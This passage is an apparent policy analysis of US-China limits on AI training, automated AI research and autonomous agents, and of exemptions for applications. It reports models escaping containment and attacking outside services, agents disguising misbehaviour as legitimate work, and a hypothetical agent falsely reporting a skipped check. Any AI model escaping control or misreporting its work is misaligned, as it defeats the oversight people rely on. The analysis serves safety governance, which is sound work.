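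Newer models that already knew the human method did better but didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. So AI has difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them. This is the most direct public test of whether AI can do the job alone, and in October 2026 it could not, but one task and one human paper are weak evidence about research in general.

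Anthropic's experience looks quite different. METR spent months inside the company, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The public has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

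The two results are compatible because a researcher with AI assistants can get twice as much done even if none of the assistants could run a project. On this evidence, AI can do much more than help with coding, but it is still some way from doing research without human involvement.

### Ways to restrict it

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter didn't specify what pacing would involve, and several groups have since tried to do so.

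The strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, predates the letter. Besides capping training, it would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second prohibition would presumably cover methods for training large models on many small, scattered machines. The ban would begin with certain kinds of machine-learning research and might be widened later. It restricts much more than automation, because it would cover research by people, including mathematics done on a whiteboard, as well as research by AI systems.

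Governments could instead set a ceiling on the computing power that a company uses for internal research. Automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a ceiling restricts both without anyone having to judge whether an idea came from a person. The ceiling could be a percentage of the company's chips or an absolute number.

The AI Futures Project would instead set a minimum share of computing power for uses other than improving capabilities. A company would have to use perhaps 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. It would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, so a company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would be doing work that every competitor could copy. If governments raised the customers' share to 100%, the rule would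 amount to a pause.

The group also proposes that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. A company could sell its newest model to a hospital straight away but would have to use an older one for its own AI research. The 60-day waiting period that Gould and Bostock modelled is a milder version of this restriction.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the July letter's reasoning in a report. It found empirical support, though with much uncertainty, for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good answer, rest more on qualitative argument. IFP still proposes a version of pacing. The government would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government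 would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, to society's defences against misuse, or to running existing models and building new applications. IFP doesn't think automation justifies such a shift yet, and it notes that AI progress under this form of pacing might still be much faster than it is today.

### A laboratory's chips under a minimum share

A hypothetical laboratory has computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips. It uses 40,000 of them to serve customers and nearly all the rest to develop better models. These figures are invented, but IFP reports that leading companies now use more computing power for development than for serving the public. The AI Futures Project's percentages would change this allocation as follows.

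| Use | Before | Under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving outside customers | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Published safety research | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| Making models more capable | 57,000 | 5,000 |

The customers get 75% more computing power, while capabilities research loses more than 90% of its share. Some safety research will also help capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is equivalent to another 5% of the company's chips, which would double the effective number of chips for capabilities research from 5,000 to 10,000.

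The rule also caps training, without anyone having to count a training run's FLOP. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second, as in the training cap calculations above, 57,000 chips can repeat the largest known run, of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in a little over three months. With 5,000 chips, it would take more than three years. In nine months, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks a run is worth continuing, 5,000 chips can do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but only if the laboratory stops all its experiments.

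A smaller company with a tenth of the chips would have 500 left for improving its models. In nine months, those could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over half of what Kimi K3 probably took. A run near the top of the range for the largest Chinese models, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would take the smaller company two and a half years and the larger one three months.

Because the rule sets percentages, it also lets companies use more chips for research as they buy more. The largest known data centre has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and five per cent of that is 75,000 chips. That is more than the imaginary laboratory had for this research before the rule existed. Governments would have to keep lowering the research share or replace it with a fixed number of chips.

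### What each restriction would take from China

In terms of applications alone, a minimum external share may be the only restraint on AI that leaves a state focused on them better off. It moves chips from research to customers, and Moonshot, for example, has had more customers than it could serve. IFP's plan would push resources towards inference and new applications, an aim much like those of the AI Plus directive.

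To stop companies from using their customers as a source of training material, the AI Futures Project would forbid them to train on customer data or on logs of how people use the model. This would also restrict application developers, who commonly improve their products by training on such data. If a hospital's diagnostic assistant keeps making the same mistake, the obvious remedy is to train it on corrected examples from the hospital. An exemption for narrow fine-tuning could solve this problem, but it would also need policing.

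China would lose more at the frontier. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power, so equal percentage limits would preserve a tenfold American advantage in research, and the worked example suggests that a small laboratory might have to stop large training runs. If instead no company could use more than 10,000 H100-equivalents for research, the imaginary large laboratory would have to release most of its research chips, while one a tenth of the size would be unaffected. Because an absolute ceiling would fall more heavily on the United States, Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for one and American negotiators would resist it.

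The research ban would burden China more than any of the other terms. A training cap lets Chinese laboratories keep making up for their shortage of chips with better methods, but a ban on research that raises general capability would stop the work they do best. It would also hurt some applications, because the same research makes models cheaper to run in a factory.

The nine-month rule would hardly affect a hospital or a factory, which could use any model on the market. It would affect software engineers at companies that both build frontier models and sell ordinary products, because both kinds of work use the same coding tools. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, 47% of software developers use AI tools every day, and AI generates half of the new code at Google. ByteDance presumably wouldn't mind if its model researchers had to use last year's coding agent, but it would object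 strongly if the engineers who write its phone assistant had to do so too. A drafter could apply the rule only to named research teams, but companies would then have a reason to move people out of them.

Inspection adds to the burden of every version. The AI Futures Project thinks American regulators could rely on auditors who have the same access as a privileged employee, backed by whistleblowers and heavy penalties. It expects rival states to also need hardware checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to a pause before these checks were ready, it thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. China's hospitals and factories would then lose their AI along with its laboratories. An application-focused state that thinks it may ever sign such a term therefore has good reason to help develop the checks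 now, whatever it thinks of the term.

### Chinese positions on self-improving AI

China's official language is favourable to such restrictions. Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" would be hard to reconcile with a closed loop, in which people control nothing after the start. Some prominent Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Western colleagues in Beijing in signing a statement on red lines for AI, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

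That red line suggests a fairly light restriction, requiring a named person to approve each large training run and each major change to how a company trains its models. Few companies make such decisions, and they make them rarely. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do with different levels of human approval, including none. An inspector could read such a list without seeing any research. China could agree to this without giving up an application or a planned model. But approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it no longer understands the work, and Chan and colleagues worry that people will lose this understanding as AI takes over the details.

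Chinese companies' plans, however, suggest an interest in automating AI research. In the September 2025 speech in which he called AGI a certainty, Alibaba's Eddie Wu described a final stage of "self-iteration", in which AI would learn for itself and help to upgrade its own models. This was a vision rather than a schedule, but the head of China's largest cloud company would not have presented it to customers if he had expected the government to forbid it. Automated research would also be especially attractive to companies that are behind, although it needs chips, which they are short of.

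A badly worded ban on "self-training" would also cover routine work. The method Epoch AI used as its baseline is a form of self-training, since the model learns from its own mistakes, but people invented it, tested it and decided to publish it. The ban might also cover Moonshot's use of its own teacher models to train K3. The Beijing scientists objected to the absence of a person, so a rule that followed them would restrict who makes the decisions and leave such techniques unrestricted.

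China's test, which separates security threats from technological competition, creates a different problem for IFP's plan. In the same report, IFP recommends more American spying on Chinese laboratories and stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which it thinks could widen the American advantage in computing power from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. It presents a longer lead as a way to gain time for safety. An official in Beijing would like the proposal to shift resources into applications but would also see that the report recommends keeping China behind. The two parts can be separated, and IFP does recommend that the countries use their AI dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on automated research and prepare ways to verify them. Chinese and American companies set a small precedent when they signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

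### Who could tell research from product work

Suppose an engineer uses a coding agent to halve the cost of running a model. The company's customers get a cheaper product. Its researchers also benefit, because one of the main ways to improve a model is to have it attempt problems many thousands of times and reinforce what worked, and each attempt now costs half as much. Because the engineer's work is both product engineering and AI research, an inspector couldn't classify it as only one of them, even after reading every line of the code.

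The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects involve both. Research is at least as hard to distinguish from product work. This counts against the research ban and the nine-month rule, since both depend on someone classifying the work, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice.

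A minimum external share mostly avoids the problem. Auditors can check that outside customers used at least 70% of the computing power by comparing the company's claim with its bills and traffic, without having to understand the research. The rule still needs a definition of the company. Alibaba, for example, is a large cloud business with a laboratory inside it. If all of Alibaba's chips count, the company may already meet the minimum for customers, and 5% of the total could be plenty for the laboratory. A company could also set up a friendly research firm and sell it computing power as an outside customer. The proposed ban on buying AI-generated data would stop one version of this, but the firm could also send back ideas.

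Chan and colleagues list fourteen things that companies, governments or outsiders could measure. As AI systems take over research, a company should use a larger share of its computing power to run models internally. It should also spend more of its research budget on computing relative to salaries, and it may employ fewer human researchers. A survey could ask how far AI was involved in each important decision. Chan and colleagues warn that none of these measures is reliable alone, and they propose that companies report the most sensitive ones to governments in confidence. The paper is a plan for collecting this data, most of which doesn't exist yet.

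METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it would be for a foreign government to collect evidence of how fast AI research is going. Anthropic had invited in METR, a friendly non-profit, but still redacted most of the key evidence, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Beijing would be unlikely to give American inspectors the kind of information that Anthropic withheld from the American public. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, but a Chinese engineer who reported a domestic laboratory to foreign inspectors would risk an espionage charge, and tracking researchers closely enough to interview them would itself be a burden.

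Counting chips is easier than monitoring research, but it still requires inspectors in other countries. According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. A complete count of the chips in China would not have included them.

### Whether less automation means less danger

If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, a ban on automated research would slow progress noticeably today, but not dramatically. Capabilities are advancing at about twice the old rate, and AI probably accounts for more than half of the increase. Without AI's help, progress would continue at up to one and a half times the old rate, so a complete ban would slow it by between a quarter and a half. The case for a restriction rests mostly on what automation might do later, if AI systems become able to develop their successors on their own.

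Many informed people doubt that automating AI research will achieve much. Real work seems to be messier than the tests used to measure AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, the forecasts are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

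The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. It is harder to train a model this way to choose which experiment to run. IFP notes that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's tests of general capability showed no recent speed-up. It adds that a shortage of data or chips could hold research back, and that full automation might only sustain the present trend as further gains become harder to find.

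Those tests covered models that outsiders could use. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which METR saw and Epoch AI didn't. That weakens the sceptics' argument from public tests but doesn't affect the argument about chips. METR's report persuaded Davidson that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but he raised his estimate of a runaway loop only moderately. A doubling of speed without more computing power rules out the strongest claims that chips are a bottleneck. Chips could still become one later, and some of the best new methods may show their value only in very large training runs.

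An application-focused state can sign without settling this dispute first. The AI Futures Project observes that the nine-month rule delays progress most if AI research is about to speed itself up and does little if it isn't, so a sceptic can accept the rule expecting little delay. If the Chinese policy advisers who doubted in 2025 that AGI was near also doubt that models will soon be able to improve themselves, they should expect the rule to slow China's frontier progress very little. They might still refuse inspections meant to guard against a danger they don't believe in, because inspections are just as intrusive if the danger isn't real.

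The AI Futures Project finds that a constant minimum external share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and less during the later, more dangerous period, when extra time would be more useful. It also leaves a large reserve of chips, because companies would keep building data centres to serve customers. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch all of these to research at once, perhaps producing faster progress than with no agreement. In an earlier plan, the group proposed deterring this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips, but by then China's chips would be running its clinics, factories and phones.

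## Limits on autonomous agents

Training caps and research restrictions apply to laboratories and might have no noticeable effect on a factory, but limits on agents restrict the product the factory is buying. A company pays for an agent so that a job gets done without an employee following every step, and a rule that requires an employee to do so removes much of what the company paid for. That makes agents the hardest area in which to write a term that costs an application-focused state little.

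In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), China's State Council set targets for the penetration of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants companies to offer "Agent as a Service" and agents to work in jobs that are dangerous or short of staff, where requiring human supervision would defeat the purpose. Local governments are adopting the same targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% figure.

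The State Council counts devices and agents together in a single percentage and does not specify how autonomous an agent must be. An official could presumably count a phone whose assistant asks before every purchase. The targets could therefore still be met under a limit on autonomy, unless the limit made agents not worth buying.

Some Chinese companies already give agents considerable freedom. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes a plant in Nanjing where the telecommunications company ZTE uses more than 80 agents to decide where and when to deliver each box on the production line. After the factory closes, one agent reads the next day's orders and has the materials moved closer to the lines. ZTE says the distance travelled to collect materials has fallen from more than 400 kilometres a month to about 160. At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee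 who can't program built an agent that helps diagnose sick cows, and the company says an assessment now takes two hours instead of a day and a half. These are the companies' own figures, reported in state media, so they are probably close to the best cases.

A survey cited by Xinhua found that 17.3% of Chinese enterprises used agents at the end of 2024 and 40.3% in the first half of 2026. If the share rises by the same number of points over the next year and a half, it will reach about 63% by the end of 2027. The government may count differently, but on this measure officials are slightly behind their target and would not welcome a treaty that slowed adoption.

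In the same article, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the information industry, says agents are not yet reliable enough at lengthy tasks to be used in companies' core operations, and that fear of data leaks and unauthorised actions also limits their use. China would therefore give up fairly little this year by accepting a ban on long unsupervised work, but it would give up more each year after that, because the length of task that models can complete has been doubling every few months.

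### Five freedoms that a rule can limit separately

"Autonomy" covers several freedoms, and an agent can have one without the others. A drafter can set separate rules for how long an agent may work without supervision and whether it may spend money or sign contracts, operate critical systems, copy itself or acquire computing power, and command weapons.

Applications probably depend most on the time agents can run unsupervised. Without it, companies would lose overnight work and much of the benefit in jobs they can't fill. Limiting it would reduce the damage an agent that had gone wrong could do before somebody noticed, and would prevent an agent from carrying out a long cyberattack in a single run. Hours are a poor unit for the limit because an agent can do in an hour what takes a person much longer, and the gap widens as models improve. A one-hour rule would therefore loosen over time, as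 a fixed FLOP cap does. Counting the important actions between checks would work better, though someone would have to decide which actions are important.

A limit on what agents can spend and sign would affect shopping assistants, travel booking and procurement. It would reduce fraud and make it harder for an agent to obtain resources that its owner never meant it to have. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, an agent with $1,000 can rent one for about three weeks. A spending limit would preserve most of the applications that a ban would rule out, and companies already set such limits for employees with a company card. The limit has to apply to the day's total as well as to each payment, because an agent could otherwise split a large payment into small ones.

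Critical systems include power grids, hospital equipment and payment networks. An agent that makes a mistake there, or that an attacker takes over, could cut off a city's electricity, so limiting access would reduce one of the larger dangers. It would also block agents from handling power dispatching and grid maintenance, which Chinese ministries called for in their May 2026 guidelines on agents (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). A drafter could let agents read data from these systems but require an engineer to make any changes. An agent that monitors the grid and drafts a switching plan would keep much of its value, except where the operator has only seconds to react.

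Very few applications need an agent that can copy itself onto machines its operator doesn't control. The danger is that nobody could then switch it off. Ordinary services start extra copies at busy times, but these copies run on the operator's account and within a quota. A rule could therefore forbid only copies and computing power outside that account or above that quota.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can restrain an agent with compute quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and an off switch. These experts might accept a rule that makes those restraints mandatory without changing their minds about the danger, because they already rely on them.

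A rule against copying restrains only operators who obey it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, give it a bank account and leave out the quota. Every limit on agents has this weakness, so these limits protect much better against accidents at law-abiding companies than against criminals.

No clinic or factory needs an agent that commands weapons. Limiting such agents would slow armed forces somewhat, but it would also lower the chance that two automated systems escalate a clash before anyone can stop them.

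### Three agents at work

The next table applies each limit to three agents an ordinary company might use. One schedules factory production, one answers customers and can issue refunds, and one administers the company's computer network.

| Limit | Factory scheduling | Customer refunds | Network administration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person must check the work every hour | Heavy: needs a night shift | Heavy: needs staff around the clock | Heavy: repairs at night have to wait |
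| Ceiling on spending | Light, unless it also buys materials | Light | Light, unless it rents servers |
| No changes to critical systems without approval | Light in most plants | Light | Heavy in a hospital or power company |
| No copies or computing power beyond a quota | None | Light: needs more copies at busy times | Moderate: starting machines is part of the job |
| No command of weapons | None | None | None |

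Hourly checks would be a particularly bad rule for the factory. If a plant had eighty agents, like ZTE's, and all of them worked through a ten-hour night, a supervisor would have to make 800 checks, or one every 45 seconds. Nobody can read a production plan that quickly, so the supervisor would soon approve everything, and the company would be paying for checks that gave no protection. A scheduling agent needs limits on what it can affect. If it can only move boxes between known locations and a person can cancel the plan in the morning, it matters much less that it worked alone for ten hours.

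For the refund agent, the cost depends on where the ceiling is. Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a day, and an employee takes two minutes to check each one. If a person had to approve every refund, the retailer would need about 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and the agent would save little work. If only refunds above 200 yuan (about $29) needed approval, and these were 5% of the total, about two people could do the work. The retailer would probably want such a ceiling anyway, because customers will certainly try to persuade the agent to grant refunds it shouldn't. A daily ceiling on total refunds would limit the loss if they succeeded.

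The network agent is the difficult case because its job requires access that an intruder would also want: administrator passwords, the power to install software on every machine and the ability to create accounts. If the agent malfunctions or someone takes it over, it already has that access. Banning it would in effect ban the product.

A narrower rule might work. The agent could read everything and make changes a person can easily undo, but it would need approval to delete backups, switch off security software or give itself new permissions. It would also have to keep its records on a machine it can't alter. If the agent made 300 changes a day and ten needed approval, one employee could review those ten properly. The rule would still delay some urgent repairs, and an agent could do harm through a series of steps that each looked reversible.

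### China's own rules for agents

China has written more policy on agents than most countries, and that policy both promotes and controls them. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies issued the guidelines that Geopolitechs translated. They propose to separate decisions that only the user may make from those an agent may make with the user's authorisation and those it may make alone. Users must be able to know what an agent does on its own and keep the "ultimate decision-making authority" over it.

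The cost of requiring human oversight depends on how regulators interpret the requirement. If a person has to approve each action beforehand, the cost rises with the number of actions. If a person only has to be able to stop the agent or reverse what it did, the cost is close to nothing, but the protection disappears when an action can't be reversed. An international term could require prior approval for irreversible actions and only the power to intervene for everything else.

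In sensitive sectors and key industries, Chinese regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. Entertainment and office work get a lighter regime of self-assessment and industry self-regulation. These rules depend mainly on where an agent is used, so a scheduling agent in a hospital could face more paperwork than an agent with administrator passwords at a toy company. An international limit should depend more on what an agent can do, because an agent that has taken over a toy company's network can attack a hospital from there.

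The guidelines contain no penalties and no starting date. The same is roughly true of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published in September. In 陈 (2026), *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, a state television interview, the law professor Wen Yuheng says the framework now lists the risks of agents separately because their online actions can have physical effects. He describes the framework as guidance, but also as a standard that regulators can use to assess companies. Chinese companies tend to take such guidance seriously.

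ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-discipline convention on agents in November, led by a government research institute. Its eight measures include better security and stronger user protection but also, unusually for such a pact, faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce.

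China's binding rules on humanlike AI show that Beijing will sometimes accept the loss of a popular product. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person for sustained emotional interaction. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen responded by switching off the custom agents that users had built. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about their lost chat histories. But Beijing avoided disrupting businesses by leaving customer-service bots and workplace assistants out of the rules.

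An international term modelled on these rules would require little of Chinese companies beyond what they are already supposed to do, so it would also change little. It might still be worth having if it made the guidelines enforceable or committed the United States to something similar. It could also use the registration platforms proposed in China's May guidelines, which would give agents digital identities and record who developed them. If an agent caused harm abroad, such a register could help investigators find its owner.

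Beijing would probably be less flexible about who controls the industry. It ordered the reversal of a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes agents, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets the order as a sign that the government now considers agents strategically sensitive. Foreign inspectors who asked how Chinese agents work would run into the same sensitivity.

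### Human control of weapons

The only promises the two governments have made to each other about autonomy concern weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. Neither country gave up much, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. The statement resembles the Seabed Treaty in this respect.

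The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 seems to go further, but it is hard to tell how far. Treasury Secretary Bessent described it in two ways in one CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report on bdnews24. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, the drone's choice of targets would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second, because a person launched the operation.

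Either version is cheap for China's civilian economy. Bessent also said that the promise had "nothing to do with competition", which is almost exactly the distinction that Chinese commentators had demanded in August. (In the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models, so the distinction may not survive long.)

A promise to require human approval for every military decision would be a substantial restriction, because armed forces want drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. Neither side could easily verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which the owner can change in minutes. A promise to require human approval only for launching major operations is easier to keep and to believe, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to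 an AI.

### What autonomy adds to the danger

In the best-known case of agents causing harm on their own, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their containment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its internal models had also hacked third parties. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. It quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who thinks nothing so far has shown more vividly how people might lose control of an advanced system.

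A model that only answers questions can't do this. It might write an equally good attack, but a person would have to carry it out. The models in July also needed tools, a route to the outside and enough time without anyone stopping them. A developer can restrict each of these without making the model less capable, which is the main argument for limiting agents. Some caution is still needed, because the developers had presumably meant to contain these models and failed.

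Agents can also misbehave in ways that are harder to notice. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) mentions Chinese studies in which agents put finishing the task ahead of safety or disguised misbehaviour as legitimate work. A factory agent that recorded a safety inspection it never carried out would be doing both. Human approval is a weak remedy because the approver may see only what the agent reports.

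The problem could get worse when many agents work together. Suppose one of eighty warehouse agents skips a stock check and reports it as done, and the others can see that nobody objected. If they copy the shortcut, the next day's production plan will depend on unchecked stock figures, even though every agent stayed within its spending ceiling and permissions.

None of the five limits addresses this kind of spread, because each applies to one agent at a time. A drafter could add a limit on how many agents may see one another's work, or require an operator to isolate the whole group after one agent cheats. Isolation after an incident would be a small burden. A general limit on connections would be a heavy one for China, whose May guidelines aim for an "intelligent internet" in which agents from different companies find each other, cooperate and make payments. ZTE's eighty agents are useful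 because they coordinate, so a rule that kept them apart would remove much of their benefit.

### Agents that never leave the laboratory

Most rules for agents take effect when a company offers a product. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no customers or users in the ordinary sense, so rules on refunds, registration in sensitive sectors or a user's final say would not have applied to them.

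Chinese law has this gap too. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The May 2026 guidelines mention research and development but treat agents mostly as products and services. Chinese officials seem aware of what might happen before release. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the standards committee TC260 warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework includes guidance for developers and an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but all of it is voluntary.

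So a treaty that limited only deployed agents would do badly on both tests. It would burden thousands of companies that use fairly well-known models and miss the newest and most capable models, which laboratories run for months before anyone else can.

A drafter could instead apply the strictest limits inside laboratories that train frontier models. Before release, a model working as an agent would have no open connection to the internet, a fixed quota of computing power and no means of copying its own parameters. Staff who could shut it down would monitor it, and the laboratory would have to report any escape within days. These rules would have no noticeable effect on factories or hospitals. They would apply to perhaps a dozen companies in the two countries, and most of them are precautions a careful laboratory should already be taking. The July incidents suggest that even leading laboratories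 were not carrying out these precautions well enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a precedent for regulating how AI developers use their own models internally. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The requirement covers reporting and planning but leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

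For China, the drawbacks would be slower frontier progress and intrusive inspection. Laboratories use internal agents for AI research, and those agents are less useful without internet access or extra computing power. Alibaba and Moonshot would lose some speed, as would their American competitors. Inspection is the harder problem, because inspectors would have to look inside the places that both governments most want to keep closed. The two governments could report escapes through the US–China channel for AI incidents without letting inspectors in, but this would depend on each side to report its own failures. A laboratory that lost control of an agent for an hour and then recovered it would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

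## Where to draw an exemption for applications

Most of the limits above come with a promise not to restrict AI use in places such as factories and hospitals. An application exemption writes this promise into a treaty by listing the uses or kinds of AI that the limits don't cover. An application-focused state loses products it wants if the exemption is too narrow, but a laboratory can continue frontier development and call it an application if the exemption is too wide.

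### Two races or one

Drafting the exemption would be easy if competition in applications had little to do with competition to build superintelligence. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a US House committee in June 2025 that America was in two AI races with China. One was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted the United States to win it. The other was to build superintelligence, and he thought countries could survive that race but not win it. He proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence, and possibly a deal if both sides could verify it. In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he warned that "conflating these races invites catastrophe".

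Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed a more concrete boundary in *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, 2025). Under his proposal, countries could race to build narrow AI for drug discovery or drone warfare, while a deal between Washington and Beijing would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

This division should appeal to a state focused on applications, which could still compete in the area it cares about. It could also appeal to American hawks, since Beall's message to Beijing was that "America will out-compete you commercially and militarily".

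The usual objection is that the same general model serves both the race to build applications and the race to superintelligence. A drug company may use a narrow model, but a factory or an office mostly buys a general model with some tools attached. Laboratories train better general models both to win customers and to reach superintelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that economic competition would still drive AI development even if governments overcame their military rivalry.

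The reply is right about products but less convincing about what developers do. A company's customers need its model to run every day, but training a much larger successor is a separate project that takes months and a very large data centre. A treaty could restrict that training without affecting the existing product. Whether an exemption can use this difference depends on how the drafter defines the activities that remain unrestricted.

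### What the draft agreement leaves free

A drafter could define the exemption by the AI's purpose, the model's breadth, the activity (running a model or changing it), or the training method. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses all four.

The article on training allows exemptions based on purpose. The coalition's technical body may "authorize specific carveouts" for medicine, self-driving cars, safety tests and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a supervised training run above the 10^24 FLOP limit. It can also create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

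The United States and China could each veto an exemption. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website If Anyone Builds It, instead requires approval from two-thirds of a fifteen-member council. If China wanted an exemption for factory robots, for example, the United States would need five other members to join it in blocking the exemption.

Scher and colleagues include a broad exemption in their article on research. It leaves unrestricted any research on "specific applications (such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, or industrial automation)", provided that the research does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. They call application research "permitted and encouraged", and their examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The companion version has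 no such clause and restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, which would include a lot of ordinary engineering.

The draft also distinguishes running an existing model from changing it. Owners may continue to run existing models on monitored chips. Fine-tuning changes a model, but writing better prompts does not.

Finally, any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist". Scher and colleagues name no techniques for this list and leave its contents to the technical body. Going by their definition of training methods, the list would have to cover network design, the procedure for adjusting parameters, data preparation and the division of work among chips. Inspectors would compare the training code with the list and suspect forbidden research if they found a method that wasn't on it.

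### Four hard cases

Each of these definitions handles some cases badly when used alone. The table shows how each one performs without the others or a training compute cap to back it up. A definition fails if it forbids a harmless application or exempts something dangerous.

| Case | By purpose | By breadth | By activity | By approved method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model fine-tuned for one factory | Works | Fails: the model is still general | Works only with an allowance for small changes | Works |
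| Biology model that designs drugs and could aid a weapon | Fails: medicine is exempt | Fails: the model is narrow | Fails: anyone may run it | Fails: its methods are ordinary |
| Driving system built on a large general model | Fails: may free the general model too | Fails: unclear whether to judge the car or the model | Works, with an allowance for updates | Fails: ordinary methods can train a general model of any size |
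| General model sold as "industrial" | Fails: the seller chooses the label | Works if inspectors can test the model itself | Works: the label is irrelevant | Fails: ordinary methods are enough |

The factory is the most common case, and the breadth definition misclassifies it. A maintenance assistant fine-tuned on one plant's fault reports can still write poems and computer programs. The plant uses a general model because the same assistant can read a manual, a sensor log and a supplier's email. An exemption for narrow models alone would exclude much of what the AI Plus directive is meant to spread. An activity rule that froze every model would also forbid this fine-tuning, but a modest FLOP allowance would permit it.

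None of the definitions handles the biology model. Drug-design software normally penalises molecules that are likely to be toxic. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment that rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The model was narrow, its normal purpose was medicine, and the company ran it on its own server. Making the chemical would still be difficult and conspicuous, but an exemption that covers this model leaves part of the work of building a weapon unrestricted.

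So an exemption for applications needs a separate exception for particular dangerous abilities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against a race to superintelligence, would put systems that can develop new bioweapons under their own agreement. That would keep the main treaty simpler, but negotiators would have to conclude two treaties.

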